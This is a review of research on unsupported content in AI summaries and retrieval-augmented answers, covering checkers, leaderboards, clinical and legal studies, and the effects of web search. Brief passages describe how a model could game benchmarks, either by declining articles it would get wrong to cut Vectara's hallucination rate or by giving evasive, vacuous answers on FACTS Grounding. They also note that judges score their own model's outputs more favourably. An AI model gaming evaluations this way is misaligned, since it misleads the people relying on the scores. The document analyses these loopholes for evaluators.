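BARTScore measures how likely a summarisation model is to write the summary from the source. It fell after nearly every edit to the court summaries. Paraphrasing lowered both AlignScore and SummaC-Conv, and shortening also lowered AlignScore. UniEval and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B were fairly steady except when GPT-4o introduced negations, which cut both scores by about half. Negations also cut UniEval's score by more than half on the other two datasets.

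The negation result is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of those edits changed the meaning. An entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with about 5% or less for every other kind of edit. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a sentence can look contradictory on its own while the whole summary keeps its meaning. But one of their examples changes a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics into a statement that they do not, and a good checker should give that version a lower score.

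Adding a source sentence raises the share of the summary that the source supports, so it isn't a neutral edit either. The paraphrasing results are more convincing evidence of a fault.

The checkers also gave low scores to the original summaries of the science fiction stories, even though experts wrote them. AlignScore gave them an average of 0.18 and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B gave them 0.56, compared with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's average of 0.84 on the court judgments. Nobody checked these summaries for errors, but experts probably didn't make that many more mistakes about stories than about court cases. A cut-off that works for one kind of document may therefore reject most good summaries of another.

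### False alarms on long documents

Zhong and Litman tested 11 checkers on four datasets of long documents in which people had labelled individual sentences or clauses. In one dataset, UniSumEval, 392 of 5,299 summary sentences contained errors. AlignScore flagged 904 sentences, and FineSurE, which has a language model judge each sentence and name the type of error, flagged 1,129. Zhong and Litman report that over 75% of the flagged sentences were correct.

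Accuracy also depended heavily on the dataset. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had an AUROC of 0.90 for whole summaries on one dataset and 0.62 on another. A version that also used the document's structure scored 0.90 on the second dataset, but did worse than the plain version on UniSumEval.

Summaries by better models were harder to grade. GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.54 for summaries by older systems such as BART, 0.43 for those by open language models, and 0.02 for those by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. In the last group, only Gemini's scores had a statistically significant correlation with human scores, at 0.14. Part of the drop is probably statistical, because if nearly all the summaries are good, their human scores vary too little for a checker's scores to correlate strongly with them.

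The remaining errors can also be subtle. One summary called Starrett Blade a space pirate, but in the story he hunts space pirates. His name and the phrase "space pirate" both appear in the source, and only two of the checkers caught the mistake.

### Newer judges on whole novels

Most of the judges so far date from 2024 or early 2025. *LongNovel* (2026) tests more recent ones on 600 summaries of Chinese and English fiction, half of them bad. The sources run from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Many of the bad summaries are ones that people wrote and language models then altered to include errors. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent:

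| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8 | 60.8 | 53.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on similar examples | 77.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 76.0 |

The paper reports that accuracy declines as sources get longer, but DeepSeek-v4-flash's accuracy does not decline. The margins of error are wide because each of the two longest lengths had only 100 summaries. At 100,000 tokens, the 95% confidence interval is 65% to 82% for GPT-5.2-chat and 75% to 90% for DeepSeek-v4-flash. The small Qwen model improved greatly with training, though it may have learned to recognise artificial errors specifically.

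Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy at 100,000 tokens from 67% to 75% but lowered the older DeepSeek-v3's from 67% to 61%. In some of the wrong verdicts, a judge reported an error but gave a correction identical to the original sentence, or labeled a paraphrase as an invention.

None of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, so a current one may well do better.

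### Estimating the true rate of bad summaries

Even a fairly accurate checker can give a very misleading picture when bad summaries are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries are bad, and a checker is right 80% of the time on both good and bad ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad summaries | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good summaries | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 230 of 1,000 summaries, so the apparent rate of bad summaries is 23% when the true rate is 5%. Only 40 of the flagged summaries, or 17%, are bad. The checker is still useful for deciding what to read first, since only 1.3% of the summaries it passes are bad.

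The true rate can be worked out if the checker's error rates are known. Let $\pi$ be the true rate, $m$ the share of summaries flagged, $s$ the share of bad summaries the checker catches, and $c$ the share of good ones it passes. The flagged summaries are the bad ones it catches plus the good ones it wrongly flags:

$$m = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives:

$$\pi = \frac{m + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

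In the example, the estimated true rate is $(0.23 + 0.8 - 1)/(0.8 + 0.8 - 1) = 0.03/0.6$, or 5%. The denominator equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is zero for a checker that does no better than chance. In that case, the true rate can't be estimated from the flagged share.

The correction is very sensitive to $c$ when bad summaries are rare. If the checker passes 82% of good summaries instead of 80%, the same 23% flagged implies a true rate of 8.1%. If it passes 78%, the true rate is 1.7%. Few tests measure $c$ that precisely. FaithJudge's 87% comes from 203 good summaries, so its margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, even assuming the summaries are independent.

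The error rates must also come from material similar to what is being checked. At its FaithBench error rates, FaithJudge would flag 13% of summaries even in a set with no bad ones. It would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary articles, so using the FaithBench rates there would correct too much. A negative result from the formula is a sign that the error rates don't fit the material.

FineSurE's results on UniSumEval show the same effect with real data. Its catch rates for each type of error imply that it found about 285 of the 392 bad sentences, or 73%, and wrongly flagged about 17% of the good ones. It therefore flagged 21% of all sentences, although only 7.4% were bad.

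False alarms add up further if one flagged sentence fails the whole summary. At a false-alarm rate of 17% per sentence, a perfect five-sentence summary would fail about 61% of the time if the mistakes were independent. This may be why splitting didn't help the stronger checkers in Tamber and colleagues' comparison. *LongNovel* gives the same explanation for a similar result. When DeepSeek-v3 checked summaries in small pieces, and every piece had to pass, its accuracy at 64,000 tokens fell from 68% to 51%. The accuracy of GPT-5.2-chat, the stronger checker, rose from 81% to 83%.

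Comparing two models is easier than measuring either one. If the checker has the same error rates on both, the difference between their flagged shares is the true difference multiplied by $s + c - 1$, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. But a checker's error rates can differ between models. FaithJudge missed more errors in summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen than in those by other models, which makes these three look better than they are.

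A safer approach is to hand-label separate random samples of the flagged and passed summaries. If 17 of 100 flagged summaries and 1 of 100 passed ones are bad, the estimated share of bad summaries in the example is $0.23 \times 0.17 + 0.77 \times 0.01$, or about 4.7%. This needs no error rates from other datasets, but the estimate for passed summaries is still rough because it is based on only one bad summary.

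## How often do current models add unsupported content to summaries?

Published rates for models released in 2025 range from about 3% of summaries to about 70% of longer answers. Much of that spread comes from differences in the documents, the judge, and the rule for what counts as a failure.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Since 2023, Vectara has ranked language models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. Its original leaderboard included more than 160 models, according to Tamber and colleagues. The company launched a harder version in November 2025.

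A model receives an article and a prompt to summarise it using only the passage, without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge. The summary may not exceed 20% of the article's length. Vectara's commercial HHEM detector then gives the summary a score from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Under these rules, adding "in England" is an error even though it is true, because the passage doesn't support it.

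The prompt also lets a model decline, with a set sentence, if the text is unreadable or insufficient. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and separately reports an answer rate, the share of articles the model summarised. Readers need both figures because a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining articles it would get wrong. A model that would get 100 of 1,000 summaries wrong has a rate of 10%. If it declines 50 of those 100 articles, its rate falls to 50 in 950, or 5.3%, and its answer rate is 95%. Vectara's list of the best 25 models is open to any model with an answer rate of at least 95%, so selective refusal could in principle nearly halve a model's hallucination rate without making it ineligible.

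The original test had about 1,000 articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. Most were short. Tamber and colleagues give a median of about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer. By 2025 the leading models had such similar high scores that the test could no longer separate them well.

Vectara's new dataset has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields including law, medicine, finance and technology. Vectara classes roughly half as low complexity, such as a magazine-style piece about panic attacks. The rest are harder, such as a page from a chip manual on how the voltage at certain pins determines a device's boot order. Rates of unsupported content were higher for the complex articles and generally rose with article length.

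At launch, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM were close behind. Gemini-3-pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. With this many articles, chance accounts for less than a percentage point either way, which is too little to explain the gap between 3.3% and 13.6%.

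Vectara sells the detector that scores the summaries, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering the detector and a companion product that corrects hallucinations. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that hallucination is common and that its detector finds it. The articles are also private, which keeps developers from training on them but means outsiders can't examine them.

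HHEM flagged only 3.3% of Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 3.3% of that model's faithful ones. For false alarms alone to explain Gemini-3-pro's rate, HHEM would have to wrongly flag Gemini-3-pro's summaries about four times as often as Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's. The figures don't limit how many errors HHEM missed, so the true rates could be higher for every model.

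### Are reasoning models less faithful?

Several of the models above 10% are reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. At least three things other than reasoning could produce the same ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't show that reasoning makes a model less faithful.

Longer summaries are more likely to contain something unsupported. If 1% of a model's sentences have an unsupported claim, a five-sentence summary has about a 5% chance of including one, and a 14-sentence summary about 13%. Vectara records average summary length and caps summaries at 20% of the article's length, but summaries of long articles can still be long.

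Another is inference. A model summarizing the clinic report might infer that 31 patients completed the trial and include that number, which is reasonable to tell a reader, but the prompt forbids inference. The third is detector error, since checkers struggle with summaries that combine facts from several places.

A better test is to run the same model with its reasoning switched on and off. Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025), a second leaderboard, makes this possible for three Claude models. It uses FaithJudge, the method that shows a judge other outputs for the same source with people's annotations, and o3-mini is the judge. Each model wrote 72 summaries of FaithBench passages and 150 of RAGTruth articles. It also answered 139 questions from supplied passages and wrote 150 descriptions of businesses from structured data. These are the results as of July 2025:

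| Model | Summaries flagged, of 222: reasoning off | Reasoning on | All outputs flagged: reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 49 | 16.1% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 54 | 18.6% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52 | 45 | 19.6% | 14.1% |

Reasoning made no difference to the summaries of the two Sonnet models. It may have helped Opus 4, though most of that model's improvement came from the other two tasks.

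Letting a model reason for longer had no consistent effect. OpenAI's o3 had 68 summaries flagged at its low setting, 55 at medium and 62 at high. The figures were 77, 67 and 74 for o4-mini, and 34, 38 and 37 for o3-mini.

These comparisons hold the model's training fixed, so they can't rule out that training a model to reason makes it less faithful even when it doesn't reason about a given summary. There is some sign of this in the Qwen team's models. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had 81 summaries flagged, compared with 46 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. But any such effect evidently doesn't occur in every family of models. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model came fourth of 46 on the whole leaderboard, with 9.8% of its outputs flagged, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 6.7%.

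None of these comparisons controls for summary length. On this evidence, the extra steps themselves are probably harmless, and the high rates on Vectara's leaderboard more likely come from how particular models were trained and how they write.

### How the documents change the rate

Rates on the FaithJudge leaderboard also depend heavily on the documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall rate, 6.3%, but 19% of its FaithBench summaries were flagged, compared with under 5% of its RAGTruth summaries. FaithBench consists of hard cases from Vectara's original leaderboard, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to performance on ordinary articles.

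Small models did much worse. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, had 76% of its outputs flagged. Newer large models were not reliably better than older ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models in the table, ranked 12th with 14.9% flagged, slightly ahead of GPT-4o with 15.9%.

Small differences in this ranking mean little. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 19% is based on 72 FaithBench summaries, so it has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, a range that includes Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25%. In addition, o3-mini, which ranked sixth, graded its own summaries.

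### FACTS Grounding and the choice of judge

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests longer answers than Vectara's leaderboards. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 requests that people wrote about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. The requests are for summaries, answers to questions or rewritten documents, and each comes with an instruction to rely only on the document. A response counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

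A model could do well on such a test by giving very little information. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which is faithful to the source but useless. The judges therefore also decide whether each response addresses the request, and any that fails to do so counts as inaccurate. Vectara instead excludes refusals from its calculation.

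In the first version, a response was disqualified only if all three judges agreed that it was evasive. This rule was lenient, and the judges were not very good at identifying evasive responses, with macro-F1 scores between 55% and 61% against human labels. Disqualification lowered most scores by 1 to 5 percentage points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

The three judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the final score averaged their verdicts. Their separate scores show how far a rate can depend on who is judging. These are the percentages of responses that each judge called accurate on the public half of the benchmark, before any disqualifications:

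| Model that wrote the responses | Judge: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 91.4 | 82.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2 | 76.0 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 88.7 | 79.5 | 86.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4 | 72.7 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| o1-preview | 69.2 | 50.1 | 65.3 |

Gemini judged 12% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses to be bad, while GPT-4o judged 27% to be bad. The rates differ because Gemini is the more lenient judge. In tests against human labels, using the prompts chosen for the benchmark, Gemini passed 56% of the bad responses and failed 5% of the good ones, while GPT-4o passed 32% of the bad ones and failed 17% of the good ones.

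The ranking also changes with the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes fourth when Gemini or GPT-4o is the judge but first when it judges itself. Jacovi and colleagues found that the judges scored their own model's responses about 3 percentage points higher on average. The effect is not consistent, since Claude ranked its own responses fourth on the private half of the benchmark.

#### The second version

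Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the same requests but replaced the three judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and revised the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored 74.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.9%. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, probably from the original judges. The preview and final Pro models may differ a little, but the change of judges is the obvious explanation for a drop of about 15 points in both Pro and Flash.

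Gemini 2.5 Pro was nevertheless the best of the 15 models. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%, while o3 and o4-mini came last with 36.2% and 29.3%. Newer models again did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5.

Results for reasoning models are also mixed. OpenAI's early reasoning models came last in both versions, but GPT-5, which can also reason, scored 24 points higher than the non-reasoning GPT-4.1.

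The new judges fail some good responses, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74% does not mean that a quarter of its responses had unsupported content. When Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 responses that people had labelled, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 83% of the good ones and GPT-5 passed 73%. If those rates held on the benchmark, a model that never made a mistake would score only about 78%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would be close to the maximum.

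In the same test, the judges passed 51% and 32% of the bad responses, so a model that got everything wrong should still score about 42%. Both o3 and o4-mini scored lower than that, so the judges must have been harsher on their responses than on the test set. Responses with several errors are easier to catch, and evasive ones also count as failures.

There is also a possible conflict of interest, since Google runs the benchmark, makes Gemini, and supplies one of the two judges. The top four models came from Google and OpenAI, which supply the judges. A 3-point preference would not account for the 7-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, though the newer judges' preference may be stronger. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the data science platform Kaggle holds the private requests and tests the models as a safeguard, but Google also owns Kaggle.

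#### The same models on both leaderboards

Six models appear on both the FaithJudge leaderboard and the second version of FACTS Grounding. The table gives the percentage of outputs that failed each test. On FaithJudge, o3 and o4-mini used medium reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 had reasoning off; the FACTS settings may differ.

| Model | FaithBench summaries | RAGTruth summaries | FACTS Grounding, second version |
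|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 5 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 5 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 13 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 11 | 54 |
| o3 | 36 | 19 | 64 |
| o4-mini | 44 | 23 | 71 |

The two Gemini models lead in every column. GPT-4.1 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on both sets of summaries but worse on FACTS Grounding.

Failure rates differ between the two benchmarks far more than the models' ranking does. Rates on FACTS Grounding are three to six times those on RAGTruth's summaries because FACTS responses are long, one bad claim makes the whole response fail, and evasion counts against the model. The RAGTruth column is more useful for choosing a model to write short news summaries, and the FACTS column for choosing one to give detailed answers about long contracts. All six models date from 2025, so neither column covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

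### What clinicians found in medical notes

Human reviewers avoid the problem of biased judges, but they are expensive, and few studies have used them on a large scale. One that did is *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*. A language model wrote 450 clinical notes from consultation transcripts, using 18 combinations of prompt and procedure. Clinicians checked all 12,999 sentences of the notes against the transcripts and looked for anything important that the notes had left out.

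Hallucinations appeared in 191 sentences (1.47%). Of these, 84 (44%) were classed as major, meaning the error could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

The 1.47% figure is a rate per sentence, so it can't be compared directly with the leaderboard rates, which are per summary and all much higher. The notes averaged 29 sentences. If the errors were scattered at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one error, and about 17% a major one. In practice errors probably cluster in the difficult consultations, which would make both figures lower. The results also pool all 18 set-ups, including early ones that the researchers later improved, so a product built on the best of them should do better than the average.

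Omissions, which a check only for unsupported content would miss, were more common than hallucinations. The clinicians judged that the notes had wrongly left out the content of 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, or 3.45%. Only 17% of the omissions were major, a much smaller share than for hallucinations, but there were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

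## Does retrieving documents reduce hallucination?

Retrieval usually reduces hallucination, in some tests by half or more, but many errors remain. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches for documents relevant to a question, and a language model answers from the results. A person who asks a model to summarise a document has already chosen the source, but RAG relies on the search, which can return unsuitable documents.

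### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Suppose a health service keeps thousands of clinic reports, and someone asks "How many patients did the Leeds clinic treat in March?" A typical system works like this:

1. A program splits every report into passages, often of a few hundred words.
2. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, as in the shortcut for checking long sources, and the program stores the lists in an index.
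3. When the question arrives, the program turns it into a list of numbers too and looks for the passages that match it best. One common score multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products.
4. The program inserts the best few passages into the prompt, along with the question and usually an instruction to rely on them.
5. The language model writes the answer.

The first two steps happen once, in advance. A chatbot with web search relies on a search engine's index instead. The model writes a query and receives a list of results with a short excerpt, or snippet, from each page. It can then open pages to read them in full.

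*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares retrieval to an open-book exam. If a model is asked for the year of an obscure court case, retrieval puts the year in the prompt. Without retrieval, the model relies on what it retained from training and may give a plausible but wrong year.

### Two places where it fails

The search can miss the text that answers the question, for example by returning the Leeds clinic's report for February. Or the search can find the right passage and the model can still write "90 patients". Let $p$ be the share of questions for which the search finds the needed text, $a$ the error rate when it does, and $b$ the error rate when it doesn't. The total error rate is

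$$E = pa + (1-p)b$$

Suppose the search succeeds 80% of the time, and the model makes errors in 5% of answers after a successful search and 40% after a failed one. The total is $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.4$, or 12%. Two thirds of the errors come from the fifth of questions where the search failed. Different repairs would have these effects:

| Repair | Total error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
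| Halve the errors made with the right text (5% to 2.5%) | 10% |
| Halve the failed searches (20% to 10%) | 8.5% |
| Halve the errors made after a failed search (40% to 20%) | 8% |
| Make no errors with the right text | 8% |
| Never fail to find the right text | 5% |

Improving search helps more here than making the model stick more closely to its source. A perfectly faithful model would still leave the total at 8%, whereas perfect search would bring it down to 5%. Teaching the model to admit that it lacks the answer after a failed search would help slightly more than cutting the number of failed searches in half, and may be cheaper.

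Once the search succeeds more than 89% of the time, most of the remaining errors come from answers that depart from the right text, and improving the model starts to reduce errors more than improving the search does.

### Experiments with retrieval on and off

In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) at Facebook ran an early comparison of chatbots with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia. They built the chatbots on BART, the model used in many of the summarisation studies. Researchers from the lab rated 100 responses from each system, in conversations about topics that were not in the training data. They counted a response as hallucinated if any of it was factually incorrect, whether or not it agreed with the retrieved passage.

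BART alone hallucinated in 68.2% of responses, while the eight versions with retrieval hallucinated in 7.9% to 21.5%. In a conversation about the French footballer Thierry Henry, BART wrote that he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. A version with retrieval correctly said he was born in 1977 and was French.

BART was a small model that stored little knowledge about the world, so there was a lot that retrieval could add. Larger models store far more, so retrieval could be less useful for them.

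#### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning, both with and without web search. The researchers chose hard questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation had three turns, and another language model wrote the follow-up questions. The tested models had to cite a source for every factual claim.

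An LLM judge then looked up a sample of the claims, reading the full text of the sources where it could. A claim counted as hallucinated if the cited source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, the judge failed a whole response if it used a software package or function that doesn't exist. These are the percentages that failed:

| | Opus 4.5, search off | Opus 4.5, search on | GPT-5.2, search off | GPT-5.2, search on |
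|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and lowered it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose in two of the eight comparisons, GPT-5.2 on law and Opus 4.5 on programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

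The rates without search are high partly because the test is severe. A model without search must recall both a fact and a source for it from memory, and a true claim with a wrong citation fails. Some of the improvement is therefore in citing and not in knowing. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure:

| | Source missing or wrong (%) | Source doesn't support the claim (%) |
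|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, search off | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Opus 4.5, search on | 7.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2, search off | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2, search on | 6.4 | 51.6 |

With search on, the models rarely invented a source, but they still often cited a real one for something it didn't contain. Fan and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the models could not open PDFs from the search results. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models may have filled in details from memory. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers than Opus 4.5, which relied more on encyclopedic pages, and this probably explains some of the gap between them.

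The judge is another source of uncertainty. In a check of about 120 claims, it agreed with the human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether a source was correct, but on only 88% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim.

#### Questions about recent events

Retrieval helps most with facts that a model could not have learned. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026, using BBC articles published within the previous day or so. The articles came from six regional services, each in a different language. Each question had five options, and a wrong choice counted as an error.

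With search, the best of six chatbots, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. GPT-5 managed 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. When the researchers turned search off for comparison, the models' accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. That is far above the 20% expected from blind guessing, so many of the right answers were evidently easy to infer. The multiple-choice format also raised scores. On a day when the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower on average without them.

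Most of the remaining errors were due to $p$ in the formula. Over 70% of the errors came from failing to find relevant text or from finding the wrong source. When a chatbot retrieved a correct source, it usually gave the right answer. In HalluHard, by contrast, the models found real sources but misreported them. A news question needs one detail from one article, while a research question may need a careful reading of a long paper.

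*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a small commercial model, and six set-ups of openly available models on facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. When the task was to judge whether a claim was true, search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points. On open questions, Luna answered 24 of 103 (23%) correctly without search. With its own web search, it was right on 93.5% of those it answered.

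### RAGTruth: errors with the passages in the prompt

Some of the errors do not come from search. *RAGTruth* measures what models do with text already in the prompt, so it comes close to measuring $a$. Six models from 2023 produced 17,790 responses by answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages per question, summarising news articles, and describing businesses from structured data and customer reviews.

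Annotators marked the exact words that the source did not support. For a question about how to prepare for an ultrasound, the source passage recommended a 3D scan between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, with the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. One model's answer wrongly gave 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures".

The labels distinguish conflicts with the source from baseless additions, and divide each into evident and subtle cases. Baseless additions were much more common than conflicts, especially in answers to questions. A separate tag marks additions that may be true, such as "in England" in the clinic summary, so that users of the data can decide whether to count them.

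Two people annotated each response independently. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained unsupported content but only 78.8% of the time on which words were at fault. Overall, 43.1% of responses had at least one marked passage, but the rate varied greatly by model and task. These percentages follow from the published counts:

| Model | Answers to questions | News summaries | Business descriptions |
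|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 8 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8 | 6 | 26 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 32 | 22 | 84 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 38 | 65 | 93 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 40 | 31 | 95 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 52 | 46 | 86 |

The business descriptions contained errors partly because some models misread missing data. If the record had no value for outdoor seating, they wrote that the business had none, which counted as an error. All of these rates are probably too low, because later annotators found many hallucinations that the original ones had missed. The rates also come from models that are now three years old.

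Very small models may hardly use the retrieved text at all, in which case better search would help them little. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 wrong answers from four models that had received a passage containing the correct answer. According to an automatic classification, most of these wrong answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage, including 61% of those from a model with 7 billion parameters and 100% of those from one with 360 million.

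### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research software have promoted RAG as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested its product and two from Thomson Reuters on 202 questions they had publicly registered beforehand. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval.

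Lawyers can be misled in more than one way, so the researchers scored both the answer and its citations. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained false information, or if it cited a source that didn't support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave a correct answer without citing anything for its main points. These are approximate percentages:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
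|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 18 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but some of that advantage came from not answering. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of practice guides, looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column, yet it produced almost as many hallucinated answers as accurate ones. When Magesh and colleagues counted only direct answers, neither Ask Practical Law AI nor the Westlaw tool was significantly more reliable than GPT-4. They also put GPT-4 at a disadvantage by instructing it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

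Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for errors. One cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for a rule about repaying fraudulent loans, but the court had decided the opposite. Because the case was real and relevant, an error like this would not count as a hallucination under LexisNexis's narrow definition of "hallucination-free", which only requires a citation to link to a real document.

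These results are two and a half years old. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, and the underlying language models have improved much since then. The study is better evidence of the kinds of error that remain with retrieval than of how often lawyers encounter them today.

### News answers by AI assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger test in 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters rated the answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, they judged accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising, and whether the answer separated fact from opinion. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, the test analysed 2,709 responses from the assistants' free consumer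 versions.

EBU (2025) found that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. That figure includes missing attributions and poor context, so it is not a hallucination rate. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, but these include outdated information as well as invented details.

Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. In the full EBU and BBC report, 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with under 25% for every other assistant.

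ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues in a BBC study of February 2025, and that this fell to 37% in the later study. Neither figure shows how much search helped, because the journalists rated answers from the assistants as people use them and did not compare the same assistants with search on and off.

Suzgun and colleagues reported much better results for news a few months later, but picking the right option about one detail is far easier than writing an answer that a journalist would accept, so their results don't show that the problem has gone away.

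### Why errors persist

#### The retrieved text is not enough

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate failures to find the right text from failures to use it well. They call retrieved text sufficient if someone could construct a plausible, definitive answer to the question from it. The passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

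The definition of sufficiency doesn't require the answer to be right, so an old report with the wrong number of patients would still count as sufficient. A program can therefore judge sufficiency without knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with one example, judged 93% of 115 difficult cases correctly.

Retrieved text is often relevant but insufficient to answer the question. For Musique, a set of questions that each require several facts, the supplied passages were insufficient 55.4% of the time. Suppose someone asks who speaks for the Leeds clinic, and the search returns the clinic report, which names no spokesman. The correct response is that the report doesn't name one, but a worse model might invent a name, such as Mark Hill.

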